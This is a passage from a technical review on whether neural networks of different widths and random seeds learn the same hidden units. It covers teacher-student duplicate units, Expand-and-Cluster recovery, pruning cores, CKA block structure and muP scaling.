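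The number of hidden units also affects how a network memorises. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyses a two-layer ReLU network that removes noise from images. It proves that if the network has at least as many hidden units as training images, and the images are distinct enough, one locally optimal solution stores each image in the weights of its own unit and leaves the remaining units unused. A network trained on five photographs of faces memorised them in this way, while one trained on 10,000 learned general patterns of variation.

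In their formulas, the memorising solution assigns each unit to a particular image, so two networks that found it on the same images would match unit for unit. The generalising solution fixes only a subspace for each cluster of similar images, and any rotation of the units within that subspace works equally well. Two generalising networks could therefore share every subspace but few individual units. This means that a high unit-matching score is not a sign that two networks have learned general features, and a low score is not a sign that they have memorised their images.

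One network can contain both kinds of feature. Zhang and colleagues prove that some units can be dedicated to duplicated images while others capture general patterns. Jermyn found that when a single item was repeated five times in a dataset of 30,000, the toy network represented that item in place of one of the five general features.

Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, observed the change from memorising to generalising in much larger networks. They trained pairs of image generators on separate sets of faces, then gave both generators in each pair the same random noise to start from. With up to 100 training images, each generator produced near-copies of its own training faces. With 100,000, the two produced nearly identical new faces. This is strong evidence that networks trained on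 separate samples can learn the same function, but the comparison covers only their outputs, which can match even when their hidden layers differ.

### Generalising and memorising networks

Morcos and colleagues directly compared the hidden layers of ten image classifiers. They trained five on a set of small photographs with the correct labels and five on the same photographs with one shared set of random labels. Both groups fitted their training labels almost perfectly, but the networks with random labels had only memorised them and could not generalise. In the early layers, all the networks were about equally similar under projection-weighted CCA. In the later layers, the generalising networks were clearly more similar to each other than the memorising networks were. Two memorising networks were no more alike than a memorising and a generalising one, even though the two memorising networks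 had learned the same labels for the same images.

Within each group, the networks' outputs agreed closely on the training images, as they had to because the networks all fit the same labels. On new images, only the generalising networks still agreed with one another, so the memorising networks had evidently fit those labels in different ways.

This comparison does not fully isolate generalisation. Photographs with the same correct label tend to look alike, so a network can partly build on similarities already in the pixels. Random labels force it to separate similar photographs and group dissimilar ones, which may leave more room for networks to differ. Morcos and colleagues suggest that all the networks need similar detectors in their early layers, but without untrained networks for comparison, the similarity there might come from the photographs alone. Even the generalising networks were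 still far from identical in their later layers.

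## What do the extra units of a wide network do?

The extra units of a wide network could detect features that a narrow network misses, repeat features that other units already detect, or contribute nothing to the output. If they only repeat features or do nothing, the two networks may have exactly the same features. These cases are hard to tell apart in a network trained on photographs, because nobody knows which features it should have. Researchers do know in a teacher-student experiment, because the student network is trained on answers computed by the teacher's hidden units.

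### Duplicates and units that cancel

*Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Şimşek, Ged and colleagues, 2021) proves what form a student network with more hidden units than its teacher must take if it reproduces the teacher perfectly. Both networks have one hidden layer and no biases. Each hidden unit adds a term aσ(w·x) to the output, where x is the input, w the unit's incoming weights, σ the activation function and a the outgoing weight. The student must contain at least one copy of every teacher unit, with the same incoming weights. The outgoing weights of a teacher unit's copies must add up to that unit's outgoing weight. Any other student units form groups with identical incoming weights and outgoing weights that add up to zero, so each group adds nothing to the output. Such a group can be a single unit with an outgoing weight of zero.

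For example, suppose a teacher with two units computes 3σ(x₁) − 2σ(x₂). This five-unit student computes the same function:

| Student unit | Incoming weights | Outgoing weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | copy of the first teacher unit |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 2 | copy of the first teacher unit |
| 3 | (0, 1) | −2 | copy of the second teacher unit |
| 4 | (1, 1) | 4 | cancels unit 5 |
| 5 | (1, 1) | −4 | cancels unit 4 |

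Units 1 and 2 together contribute 3σ(x₁), unit 3 contributes −2σ(x₂), and units 4 and 5 cancel each other. The weights of the cancelling pair are arbitrary. A student trained from another seed might have its cancelling pair at (1, −2), or it might have three copies of the second teacher unit and no cancelling pair. The two students would both contain the teacher's units but might have nothing else in common. A cancelling pair with large incoming weights would also have a large variance, so it could dominate a CKA comparison.

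The copies are unavoidable because the student's output minus the teacher's is zero for every input. Combining the terms with the same incoming weights turns this difference into a sum of terms cσ(w·x), each with a different w. For a suitable σ, this sum can be zero for every input only if every c is zero. For w = (1, 0), c is the sum of the outgoing weights of the student's units with these incoming weights, minus 3, so the student must have at least one such unit. For w = (1, 1), which the teacher doesn't use, c is the sum of the student's outgoing weights alone, so these must sum to zero.

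The theorem has strong assumptions. The student has to match the teacher on inputs that cover the whole input space, not just on a finite training set. The teacher must be the smallest network that computes its function, and the only one of that size apart from reorderings of its units. The activation function must be smooth and lack certain symmetries around zero, which excludes the ReLU and the standard sigmoid. Şimşek and colleagues chose a function that meets this condition and trained 50 students with ten hidden units each to match a teacher with four. All 50 reached an error below 10⁻¹⁶, and each of their 500 hidden units was either a copy of a teacher unit or part of a cancelling group. Among the cancelling units, 34 had an outgoing weight of zero, 54 belonged to pairs, and the rest formed larger groups.

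*Expand-and-Cluster* extends the list of unit types to networks with biases and common activation functions, including the ReLU.

| Type | Incoming weights | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | those of a teacher unit | together, the same as the teacher unit |
| Zero-type | arbitrary, but identical within the group | nothing |
| Constant | all zero | a constant, which a later bias can offset |
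| Linear group | w for some units, −w for others | a linear function |
| Off-bound | place the unit's switching point outside the data | zero or a linear function on the data |

Linear groups exist because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Since ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z, a ReLU student can also copy a teacher unit with the sign of its input reversed and use other units to supply the z. This is a problem for unit matching because, if z follows a normal distribution with mean zero, ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) have a correlation of −0.47, even though both units switch at z = 0.

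### Why a wider student finds the teacher more easily

A student with as many units as its teacher could copy it exactly, but training often gets stuck first. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens with ReLU units. A unit's switching point can drift outside the data, leaving the unit either always zero or always linear. Two student units can also end up copying the same teacher unit, leaving another teacher unit without a copy. Both are harmless in a wider student if enough other units remain to copy the rest of the teacher.

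Şimşek and colleagues approached the same question by counting. In a wide student, perfect solutions form continuous families, because shifting outgoing weight from one duplicate to another doesn't change the output. There are also families of points at which training can stall because the student has only imitated a smaller network. For a four-unit teacher, their formulas give these counts:

| Student width | Families of perfect solutions | Stalling families for each optimal three-unit network |
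|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 36 |
| 5 | 360 | 150 |
| 10 | about 20.5 million | 55,980 |

When a student has the same width as its four-unit teacher, each optimal three-unit network produces more stalling families than there are families of perfect solutions. At width 10, there are about 366 perfect families for every stalling one. These counts don't measure how many starting points lead to each family, but wider students also did better in experiments. From 50 random starts, only some five-unit students found a perfect solution, while 45-unit students found one consistently. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* that extra units also make perfect solutions more probable near typical starting weights.

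The extra width a student needs depends on the teacher. Sandbrink and colleagues compared teachers whose units had incoming weights in very different, random, or nearly identical directions. In almost all settings, students copied teachers with very different directions most often and those with nearly identical directions least often. Students also succeeded less often when the teacher had more units, and more often when there were more inputs. Much of the theory uses only random teachers, which hides this variation. A student twice as wide as its teacher may therefore have more units than it needs for one teacher and too few for another.

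### Recovering the teacher from several wide students

If each wide student contains the teacher's units plus arbitrary surplus ones, one can separate the two by checking which units recur across seeds. The Expand-and-Cluster method does this in four steps:

1. Train students of increasing width on the teacher's outputs until the error gets close to zero.
2. Train several students of that width from different random starts, and reduce their error as far as possible.
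3. Collect the incoming weights of all their hidden units and group similar ones into clusters. Discard clusters that are too small, because their units appear in too few students, and clusters whose members point in different directions. From each remaining cluster, keep the unit that belongs to the student with the lowest error.
4. Assemble these units into a new network and train it briefly to remove the remaining error.

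The clustering must account for the symmetries of the activation function. For ReLU units, it compares only the directions of the incoming weight vectors, because their lengths are arbitrary, and it treats opposite directions as the same. A regression then supplies any missing linear part of the output. For a network with several hidden layers, the method recovers the first layer, trains new students on that layer's outputs and repeats the procedure.

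In one test, the teacher had four inputs and four hidden units. None of the 20 students with four units reached zero error. But the method recovered a four-unit network from the students with 8, 16 or 32 units, and its error was zero up to machine precision. The wider students had therefore learned all the teacher's units.

The researchers then built 150 teachers with 2, 4 or 8 hidden units and between 2 and 32 inputs, and made them deliberately difficult by giving them outputs that resembled XOR or a checkerboard. Using students four times as wide as their teachers, they correctly identified 118 of the 150. In 111 of these, the recovered network had exactly the right number of units. In the other seven, it had up to four extra units, all zero-type or constant. Most difficulties came from teachers with many units per input. For these, even students eight times as wide did not always reach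 near-zero error in a reasonable training time, although longer training helped.

This is strong evidence that networks with different widths and seeds can share individual units. But these networks compute almost exactly the same function, and the method selects units because they recur. If only one student had learned a feature, it would end up in a small cluster and be discarded with the surplus units. Discarding it makes sense when a teacher defines the correct features, but in an ordinary network a rare feature could still be important.

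### Collapse onto finitely many directions

Liang, Jacobs and Montúfar (2026), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming a teacher. They studied an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network that learns to predict numbers from M training examples with d inputs each. The training method is gradient descent with a little random noise in each step, and with weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights. They treat each hidden unit's incoming weights and bias as a single vector. In the limit of vanishing noise, these vectors all lie along at most

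2P − 1

directions, where P is the number of ways to divide the training inputs into two groups with a flat boundary, such as a straight line if there are two inputs. The division that puts every example on the same side counts as one of these. ReLU units whose vectors have the same direction are duplicates apart from scale, so a network with at most 2P − 1 hidden units can compute the same function.

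The boundary can divide three points that form a triangle in four ways, by separating any one of them from the other two or by leaving all three together. This gives at most seven directions. In general, P is at most the sum of the binomial coefficients "M − 1 choose i" for i from 0 to d.

| Inputs (d) | Training examples (M) | Largest possible number of directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 10 | 91 |
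| 2 | 33 | 1,057 |
| 2 | 100 | 9,901 |
| 10 | 100 | about 35 trillion |

The bound doesn't depend on the network's width, but it grows so quickly with the data that it soon barely constrains networks of ordinary size. With 33 examples in two dimensions, it already exceeds 1,000. But the actual number of directions can be much smaller. In a simulation with 1,000 hidden units and two inputs, the incoming weights and biases aligned along a small number of directions. Liang and colleagues report that trained networks often also contain a group of units with weights near zero, which contribute almost nothing.

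They also prove that no two of the directions produce the same pattern of positive, zero and negative values across the training examples, and that each direction activates at least one example. An infinitely wide network thus contains vast numbers of duplicates, but the features left after merging them are all different.

The proof requires the number of units to become infinite before the training time does, and weight decay must not vanish. For the result about directions, Liang and colleagues also assume that the distribution of the units' weights converges as the noise disappears, which nobody has proved in general. The directions also depend on the training examples, so the theorem does not imply that two networks trained on separate samples learn the same directions, or that a network trained on more data keeps the directions it would have learned from less.

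### Removable and redundant units in image classifiers

In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) looked for surplus units in ordinary classifiers between a quarter and four times the standard width. They distinguished prunable units, which can be removed without much effect on the network's answers, from redundant units, whose activations are weighted sums of other units' activations. To estimate the number of prunable units, they silenced random sets of units and measured how many they could silence before more than 20 per cent of the test images received a different label. They calculated the number of redundant units in a layer as its width minus the number of principal components (the main axes of variation) needed to account for 95 per cent of the variance in its activations.

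A unit can be redundant without being prunable, or the reverse. In the five-unit student, units 4 and 5 are redundant because they have identical activations, but neither is prunable by itself. Removing unit 5 alone would leave an error of 4σ(x₁ + x₂), while removing both would not change the output. A unit with an outgoing weight of zero is always prunable, even if no combination of other units reproduces its activations.

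In nearly all the experiments, doubling the width more than doubled the numbers of prunable and redundant units. The exceptions were redundant units in Inception-v3 classifiers and prunable units in ResNet56 classifiers trained on random labels. The spread of the starting weights influenced which kind appeared. Some AlexNets tolerated the removal of units much better as they became wider, while otherwise identical AlexNets with a different spread developed more strongly correlated units instead. Redundant units multiplied just as quickly in networks that had memorised random labels, so surplus units are not evidence that a network has learned general features.

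The remaining units became more numerous too, although they less than doubled. By these measures, then, extra width did not produce only surplus units.

The measure of redundancy is imperfect because a direction with little variance can still be essential. Casper and colleagues ignored 5 per cent of the variance, and they report similar trends when ignoring up to 15 per cent. In the two-unit XOR network B, the second principal component accounts for only 7 per cent of the variance, so at the 15 per cent threshold their method would count one of the two units as redundant, even though no weighted sum of the first component and a constant gives the XOR value.

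Untrained layers can also become more redundant as they widen. If a layer has no ReLU and its inputs vary in only 50 directions, its activations can't vary in more than 50 directions. Doubling the layer from 100 to 200 units would then triple the number of exactly redundant units, from 50 to 150, before any training. Casper and colleagues calculate that redundancy in randomly initialised networks should grow in proportion to width, but in this example it grows faster. Measuring untrained networks of each width on the same photographs would show how much of the increase comes from training.

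Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021), in *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, found that redundancy can be useful. In the last hidden layer of wide image classifiers, the units split into groups that carried the same information and differed only by independent noise. Above a critical width, the number of groups grew in proportion to the width. This happened only if the networks fitted their training data perfectly and were trained with regularisation, which discourages overly complex solutions.

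*An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) calls these groups clones and reports that test error is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the width, so a layer four times as wide would have about half the test error. Averaging independent measurements reduces their error at the same rate, so the extra units can improve accuracy without detecting anything new. Any sufficiently large group of units counts as a clone, so the redundancy is between groups, and their individual units need not match one-to-one.

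### The core that remains after pruning

If all the extra units of a wide network were dispensable, networks of every width could be cut down to about the same size. Schoots, Jackson and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* by removing individual weights instead of whole units. They repeatedly deleted the smallest 2 per cent of the weights in each layer of a trained network, without retraining it, until accuracy on held-out images had dropped by 5 per cent. They call the remaining weights the network's core.

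The table shows the results for fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. The standard version has two hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, and the other versions multiply both widths by the same factor. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Relative width | Weights before pruning | Average share remaining | Approximate core |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 23,920 | 70.6% | 17,000 |
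| 0.5 | 125,600 | 50.7% | 64,000 |
| 1 | 266,200 | 43.3% | 115,000 |
| 2 | 592,400 | 39.0% | 231,000 |
| 5 | 1,931,000 | 32.2% | 622,000 |

Pruning left 32 per cent of the weights in the widest network, which is more weights than the standard network had before pruning. If the core had stayed the same size as in the standard network, only 6 per cent would have remained. The core also grew in two types of convolutional network. In the residual networks, pruning left about 54 per cent of the weights at every width.

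These results partly agree with those of Casper and colleagues. In the fully connected networks, both the core and the removable part grew, and the removable part grew faster than the whole network, as Casper and colleagues found for units. The clearest disagreement is in the residual networks, where the core grew about as fast as the whole network. The tests also differ in ways that could affect the outcome. Casper and colleagues removed units at random and checked whether the labels changed, whereas Schoots and colleagues removed the smallest weights and checked accuracy.

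Schoots and colleagues considered three explanations for the growing core:

- Weights that start small may stay small and removable, so that the removable share is the same at every width. In the fully connected networks this was not the case. In the first layer of the widest ones, only 3 per cent of the weights were among the smallest 40 per cent both before and after training, compared with 16 per cent expected by chance. In convolutional networks trained with Adam, the overlap was well above chance.
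- Wider networks may compute different functions that need more weights. The widest fully connected networks did classify similar sets of images correctly, while the narrowest differed greatly from one another. The convolutional networks showed no clear pattern by width.
- Wider networks may use their additional units to separate features that narrower ones combine. Schoots and colleagues had only indirect evidence for this, from earlier work on how selectively units respond to different classes.

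A larger core could also result from duplicate units, so the size of the core is not a count of features. Suppose that ten identical units, each with an outgoing weight of 0.3, together reproduce one teacher unit with an outgoing weight of 3. Removing four of them reduces their combined weight from 3 to 1.8. A single unit with a weight of 3 would be enough, but pruning can't produce one, because it deletes weights without increasing the others. A classifier can tolerate some shrinkage, because its label depends only on which output is largest, but its answers will change if some features shrink more than others.

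An experiment in *Expand-and-Cluster* supports this interpretation. The researchers took students four times as wide as a 128-unit teacher and tried to reduce them to the teacher's size. Clustering did this with low error, but none of the three established pruning methods they tried did. Pruning can thus leave too many weights even when a much smaller network would work as well.

### Why exact recovery may not carry over to natural data

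*Expand-and-Cluster* also applied its method to real images, still using teacher networks of known size. The researchers trained teachers on digits, clothing or small photographs, then trained students to reproduce the teachers' numerical outputs instead of the true labels. For a 256-unit teacher trained on digits, the recovered network had about 258 units. For a 64-unit ReLU teacher trained on small photographs, it had about 123, so the method did not always recover the teacher's size. The method also needs the teacher's numerical outputs for all classes, not just the most likely label.

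The true labels of photographs don't come from a small network with one hidden layer, and there may be no finite network that labels every possible photograph correctly. If several different networks of the smallest size do equally well, the theorem of Şimşek and colleagues doesn't determine which one a wider network will copy. If no available width fits the task exactly, an extra unit can always reduce the error a little by detecting something new. We would then expect the number of features to grow with width, alongside any duplicates.

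A finite training set also constrains the student less than the theorem does. A student can match the teacher on every training example and differ from it on all other inputs, so its units need not be copies of the teacher's. An extreme case is the memorising solution of Zhang and colleagues, which has one unit per training image and may have almost as many different features as examples.

Even with a teacher and unlimited examples, training usually stops before the student's units become exact copies of the teacher's. Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026), in *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, trained a ten-unit student of a two-unit teacher. On average, the cosine similarity between a student unit's incoming weights and those of the closest teacher unit was about 0.999, where 1 means an identical direction. They then selected the subset of student units that best preserved the layer's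 patterns of positive and negative activations, without using any information about the teacher. When the student's units were exact copies, the best subset of two contained one copy of each teacher unit, but with the trained student they had to keep four units before the subset represented both teacher units equally. For a 25-unit student of a five-unit teacher, they had to keep 15 units instead of five.

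The students didn't need 4 or 15 units to compute the teacher's function, because one good copy of each teacher unit, with its outgoing weight increased to make up for the missing duplicates, would still reproduce the output almost perfectly. But the small differences between copies were enough that a method that examined only their activations counted them as distinct units. In an ordinary network, with no teacher for comparison, it would be hard to tell such differences from additional features.

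## Do networks become more alike as they get wider?

If networks trained from different seeds eventually use their extra units for the same features, two wide networks should be more alike than two narrow ones. Researchers have mostly tested this by comparing whole layers instead of pairing units. At each width, they train several networks from different seeds and measure how similar the networks are to one another, which gives a seed ceiling for that width. A ceiling that rises with width shows that width makes the outcome of training more predictable, but not that a wide network contains a narrow one's features.

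### Early evidence from image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues trained groups of five classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their standard network had eleven convolutional layers, with 64 filters in the first and 512 in the last. They multiplied all the widths by the same factor, using 13 factors from 0.25 to 7, and measured similarity within each group with projection-weighted CCA. The wider networks were more accurate and much more similar to each other. Across pairs of networks, test accuracy had a correlation of −0.96 with CCA distance. This doesn't show that similarity improves generalisation, since width could be responsible for both.

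Morcos and colleagues sampled 128 filters from each final layer, which was the whole layer in the narrowest networks but less than 4 per cent of the 3,584 filters in the widest. They point out that this should, if anything, make the wide networks look less similar than they are.

The fixed sample also complicates their explanation. In an infinitely wide network with random weights, each unit computes a random function drawn from the same distribution, so they argue that the CCA distance should go to zero as the number of units increases. But they compared 128 filters at every width, and two sets of 128 draws from one distribution are no more alike when they come from large layers than when they come from small ones. Something else must have changed with width. The distribution might vary less between seeds in wide networks, or the activations might vary in fewer directions, so that 128 filters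 cover a larger share of those directions.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* found the same trend with CKA, using all the units. As width increased, CKA between networks with different seeds approached 1, and it levelled off at smaller widths in the early layers than in the later ones. Networks were also generally more similar to others of their own width than to the widest network.

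That last result means narrow networks probably differ from wide ones in some systematic way, rather than just being noisier. If a narrow network were a wide one plus independent noise that averages to zero, it would resemble a very wide network more than another narrow one, because only one of the two networks compared would be noisy. For example, a CKA of 0.64 between two narrow networks would imply about √0.64, or 0.80, between a narrow network and a very wide one. In practice, CKA was usually higher between two narrow networks.

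### Block structure

More width can also make networks less alike. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNet image classifiers up to ten times the standard width, with ten seeds for each design. In very wide or very deep networks, many consecutive layers had nearly the same representation, a pattern they called block structure. This pattern depends on a network's size relative to its training set, and it appeared in narrower networks too when they trained on fewer images.

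A single direction causes it. In every layer of the block, the first principal component (the direction with the most variance) accounts for a large share of the variance, and it passes almost unchanged from one layer to the next. When Nguyen and colleagues removed this component, the block nearly disappeared. CKA is sensitive to such a component because one can write it as

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / (√Σλᵢ² √Σμⱼ²)

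Here λᵢ is the variance along X's i-th principal component, and uᵢ is the pattern of values that component takes across the inputs, scaled to length 1. μⱼ and vⱼ are defined the same way for Y. If one component dominates both layers, CKA is close to the squared correlation between the two dominant patterns, whatever the other components contain.

That correlation is high for all the layers in a block within one network, but low between networks trained from different seeds. The block's layers therefore score as highly dissimilar across networks, while layers outside the block still show some similarity. ResNets with 38 layers at the standard width had no block, and their layers were almost as similar across seeds as within a single network. Wide and deep networks without blocks also resembled each other, and layers at the same relative depth corresponded.

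A low CKA inside a block is weak evidence that the networks have different features. Suppose two layers, one from each network, each vary in ten directions. Nine of these directions are identical in both layers, but the tenth is uncorrelated between them and accounts for 90 per cent of each layer's variance. CKA is then at most 0.012, even though the mean canonical correlation is 0.9.

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, found that a small group of images produces very large activations along the private component. These images share a simple property, often their background colour. The dominant images had blue backgrounds in one 164-layer ResNet and white backgrounds in another that differed only in its seed. Plain blue images strongly activated only the first network, and plain white images only the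 second. When the researchers left out the most dominant 10 per cent of images, the block disappeared in all three networks they examined, and for one of them leaving out 1 per cent was enough.

These networks clearly differ in which property they amplify, but both may still represent blue and white backgrounds, since a network can represent a property even if its response to it is smaller. The amplified component seems to contribute little to the task. In the 2020 experiments, linear classifiers trained on successive layers of a block hardly improved, and removing parts of the block barely reduced accuracy.

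This disagreement isn't inevitable in wide networks. In the 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty whenever the first principal component accounted for more than 20 per cent of a layer's variance. The penalty removed the blocks without reducing accuracy, and it made networks trained from different seeds more similar. Starting from a network already trained on other data also made them more similar.

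### Why theory predicts agreement

Theories of very wide networks treat a layer as a sample from a population of units. Simon and colleagues explain that, in the limit of infinite width, one can describe how the whole population changes during training without tracking individual units. A network of finite width approximates this limit, and different seeds give different samples.

For a layer of N units, the entry for inputs x and x′ in CKA's similarity table is, up to centring and scale,

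K(x, x′) = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢ(x)hᵢ(x′)

where hᵢ(x) is the activation of unit i. This is an average over units, so it behaves like the result of an opinion poll. If the units are independent draws from one distribution, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, and a layer four times as wide has half the error. Two wide layers agree because both are close to the population average.

Sampling also affects which features a network has. Suppose one unit in a thousand in the population detects a particular property. A layer of 100 units then has about a 10 per cent chance of containing one, a layer of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance, and a layer of 10,000 almost certainly contains one. Two narrow networks could therefore share common features but have different rare ones, while two wide networks would share the rare ones too.

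Individual units need not match, even in very wide layers. Two large samples from a population of units spread over many directions have nearly the same average but few identical members. This may be why Brown and colleagues found that one-to-one matching scores hardly improved when they made ResNets up to 32 times wider. Units would match much better if training collapsed the population onto a few directions, as can happen in two-layer ReLU networks with weight decay.

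### Lazy and feature-learning networks

Very wide networks can be alike without having learned any features. Whether they learn features depends on how the size of the initial weights changes with width.

Suppose training has to change a network's output by 1, the last hidden layer has N units, and we ignore changes to the outgoing weights. If those weights are about 1/√N in size, each activation needs to change by only about 1/√N, or 0.01 with 10,000 units, because N contributions of 1/N add up to 1. If the weights are about 1/N instead, each activation has to change by about 1. Researchers call the first regime lazy, because the hidden features barely move from their random starting point, and the second rich or feature-learning.

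The same contrast appears at ordinary widths. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment that trains a student network with 200 ReLU units to match a three-unit teacher. When they multiplied the student's output by a small factor, the incoming weights of its units grew and clustered around the directions of the teacher's weights. With a large factor, the student's weights hardly moved, although the error still fell.

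In the lazy regime, the similarity table is also an average over units, but the units are random. Two sufficiently wide lazy networks therefore have nearly the same table before training and nearly the same one afterwards. A CKA that approaches 1 as width grows is consistent with both regimes, so the trend alone doesn't show that wide networks learn the same features. Untrained networks of the same widths would provide the missing control.

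### Scaling the training settings with width

Using the same learning rate for networks of different widths also makes the comparison unfair. At each training step, the common optimiser Adam changes each weight by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. A unit that receives input from twice as many units sums the effects of twice as many weight changes. If these effects all push in the same direction, the unit's activation changes twice as much per step.

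The maximal update parameterisation, or muP, corrects for such effects so that features change by a similar amount at every width. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the muP rules alongside the standard ones. The table shows how each setting changes when every hidden layer doubles in width. Standard practice leaves the learning rates unchanged.

| Weights | Initial variance, standard | Initial variance, muP | Learning rate, muP with plain gradient descent | Learning rate, muP with Adam |
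|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to first hidden layer | same | same | doubles | same |
| Between hidden layers | halves | halves | same | halves |
| Last hidden layer to output | halves | falls to a quarter | halves | halves |

The muP rules specify only how training settings change with width, so at any one width, suitable constants make muP and standard training identical. The main practical benefit of muP is that the best learning rate stays nearly constant as the network widens, so engineers can tune it on a small model and reuse it for a large one. Under the standard rules, the best rate falls as width increases.

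In their early experiments, Morcos and colleagues trained all their networks with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, although the widest were 28 times as wide as the narrowest. If they had used muP to scale the rate up from the narrowest network, the hidden layers of the widest would have had a rate of about 0.00004. They also trained 200 networks of one design with various learning rates, and the final representations formed five clusters that corresponded to those rates, which shows that the learning rate can affect which representation a network learns. Part of the trend with width could therefore be an effect of the learning rate, although the networks' normalisation layers, which keep activations at a standard scale, may have reduced the problem.

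### Agreement across widths under muP

*Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues, 2023) used muP to test how wide a network must be before extra width makes little difference. Most of the training used fresh data instead of repeating the same examples many times.

| Training data | Passes through the data | Width needed for nearly consistent behaviour |
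|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (5 million small images) | 1 | about 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 4, with randomly altered images | about 512 |
| Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia text) | 1 | about 4,000 |

Harder tasks needed wider networks, but all these widths are within the range that engineers use. Above these widths, networks had similar training losses and gave similar outputs for individual test examples. Their hidden layers were also similar. Their similarity to the widest network's layers, measured by CKA, rose steadily with width, and in language models the attention patterns converged.

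Training changed the layers in a consistent way across widths, so this agreement was not simply left over from the networks' random start. Before training on CIFAR-5m, the sums that units feed into their activation function followed a bell curve. After training, they no longer did, but their distribution was still almost the same at every width. However, a distribution that pools all the units doesn't show what any individual unit responds to. Vyas and colleagues did not find the same consistency with the parameterisation that leads to lazy training, even though it also has an infinite-width limit.

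Narrow networks matched the wide ones early in training but did worse later. Part of the gap came from random initialization, and averaging the outputs of several narrow networks removed that part. But the average still did worse than a single wide network. Vyas and colleagues call the remaining gap the "bias of narrower width", and at small widths it was much larger than the part due to initialization.

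This is evidence against the simple sampling picture, in which the units of narrow and wide networks come from the same population. If a network has one hidden layer and its output is an average over its units, then the average of ten 100-unit networks is a 1,000-unit network. Under the sampling picture, it should perform about as well as a 1,000-unit network trained as a whole. The experiments used deeper networks, for which this equivalence isn't exact, but the large gap in performance suggests that units develop differently in a narrow network. This would also help explain why networks of the same width resembled each other more than they resembled the widest one.

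Vyas and colleagues traced the bias in a simplified model, a small network in the lazy regime that learns a polynomial. This network learns some components of its task faster than others. Width hardly affected these speeds, but the slow components made up more of the task in narrower networks. They found a similar pattern in their trained image classifiers.

Networks of different widths agreed less when they trained on repeated data. On a set of 200,000 images that the networks saw many times, the differences in test performance nearly vanished at the largest widths, but the differences in training loss did not. With 50,000 images, half of them mislabelled, networks of different widths diverged clearly, and some averages of narrower networks outperformed averages of wider ones. The ResNets with block structure had also trained on the same images for 300 passes, so repetition might explain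 why those trained from different seeds differed while the networks of Vyas and colleagues grew more alike with width. However, the two sets of experiments also scaled their training settings differently, so separating the causes would require testing both scaling methods on both kinds of data.

Simon and colleagues describe a widespread belief among theorists that practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. They call this the Discretization Hypothesis, and say it would be false if finite size brought a general benefit that nothing else could provide. Narrower networks did better on the mislabelled images, but that doesn't refute the hypothesis, because other methods of limiting overfitting might provide the same benefit.

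### Reading wide networks with a tool trained on narrow ones

Agreement across widths has a practical use. A metanetwork takes another network's weights as input and predicts something about that network. Ma and colleagues trained metanetworks on narrow networks and tested them on ones up to 42 times as wide. In one task, each input network encoded a picture of a digit or an item of clothing, which the metanetwork had to identify. In another, the metanetwork had to predict an image classifier's test accuracy.

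An adapted version of the metanetwork gives the same output when units in the input network are duplicated and their outgoing weights are reduced to compensate. It also reads the weights only through matrix multiplication. Its performance stayed almost constant across widths when the input networks had been trained with muP, but declined when they had been trained with standard settings. The metanetwork was trained on the same networks in both conditions, because muP and the standard settings coincided at the training width, so the difference must come from how the wider networks had developed.

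Ma and colleagues also prove a version of the sampling picture. Under muP, the weights attached to each unit of a one-hidden-layer network behave like independent draws from a distribution that doesn't depend on width. With standard settings, the weights of networks of different widths move further apart as width grows, by the paper's measure of distance, even before training. The experiments are weaker evidence about features than the theorem, because a metanetwork only needs to recover the function that the input network computes to identify the encoded image, and different hidden features can produce the same function.

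### Which early results could be due to chance?

CKA between unrelated layers rises with width when the number of inputs is limited, so some of the early evidence that wider networks are more alike might be an artefact. The three main studies differ in how much this effect could have distorted their results.

| Study | Units compared | Protection against chance similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Morcos and colleagues | 128 at every width | the same number of units throughout |
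| *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* | all | none |
| Nguyen and colleagues, 2020 | all | an unbiased estimator |

Nguyen and colleagues needed the correction because they computed CKA in batches of 256 images. With ordinary CKA, two unrelated layers that each vary equally in 1,000 directions would score about 0.80 on such a batch. Their main finding was also the opposite, that the widest networks were less similar.

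*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* is the most exposed to chance similarity, but chance is unlikely to explain its trend. With the 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set, chance CKA would reach 0.1 only if both layers varied about equally in some 1,100 directions. Activations in real layers usually vary mainly in far fewer directions. In the last hidden layer, the paper found that two networks shared a subspace of only about ten dimensions. Correcting for chance would probably lower the scores slightly without removing their rise towards 1.

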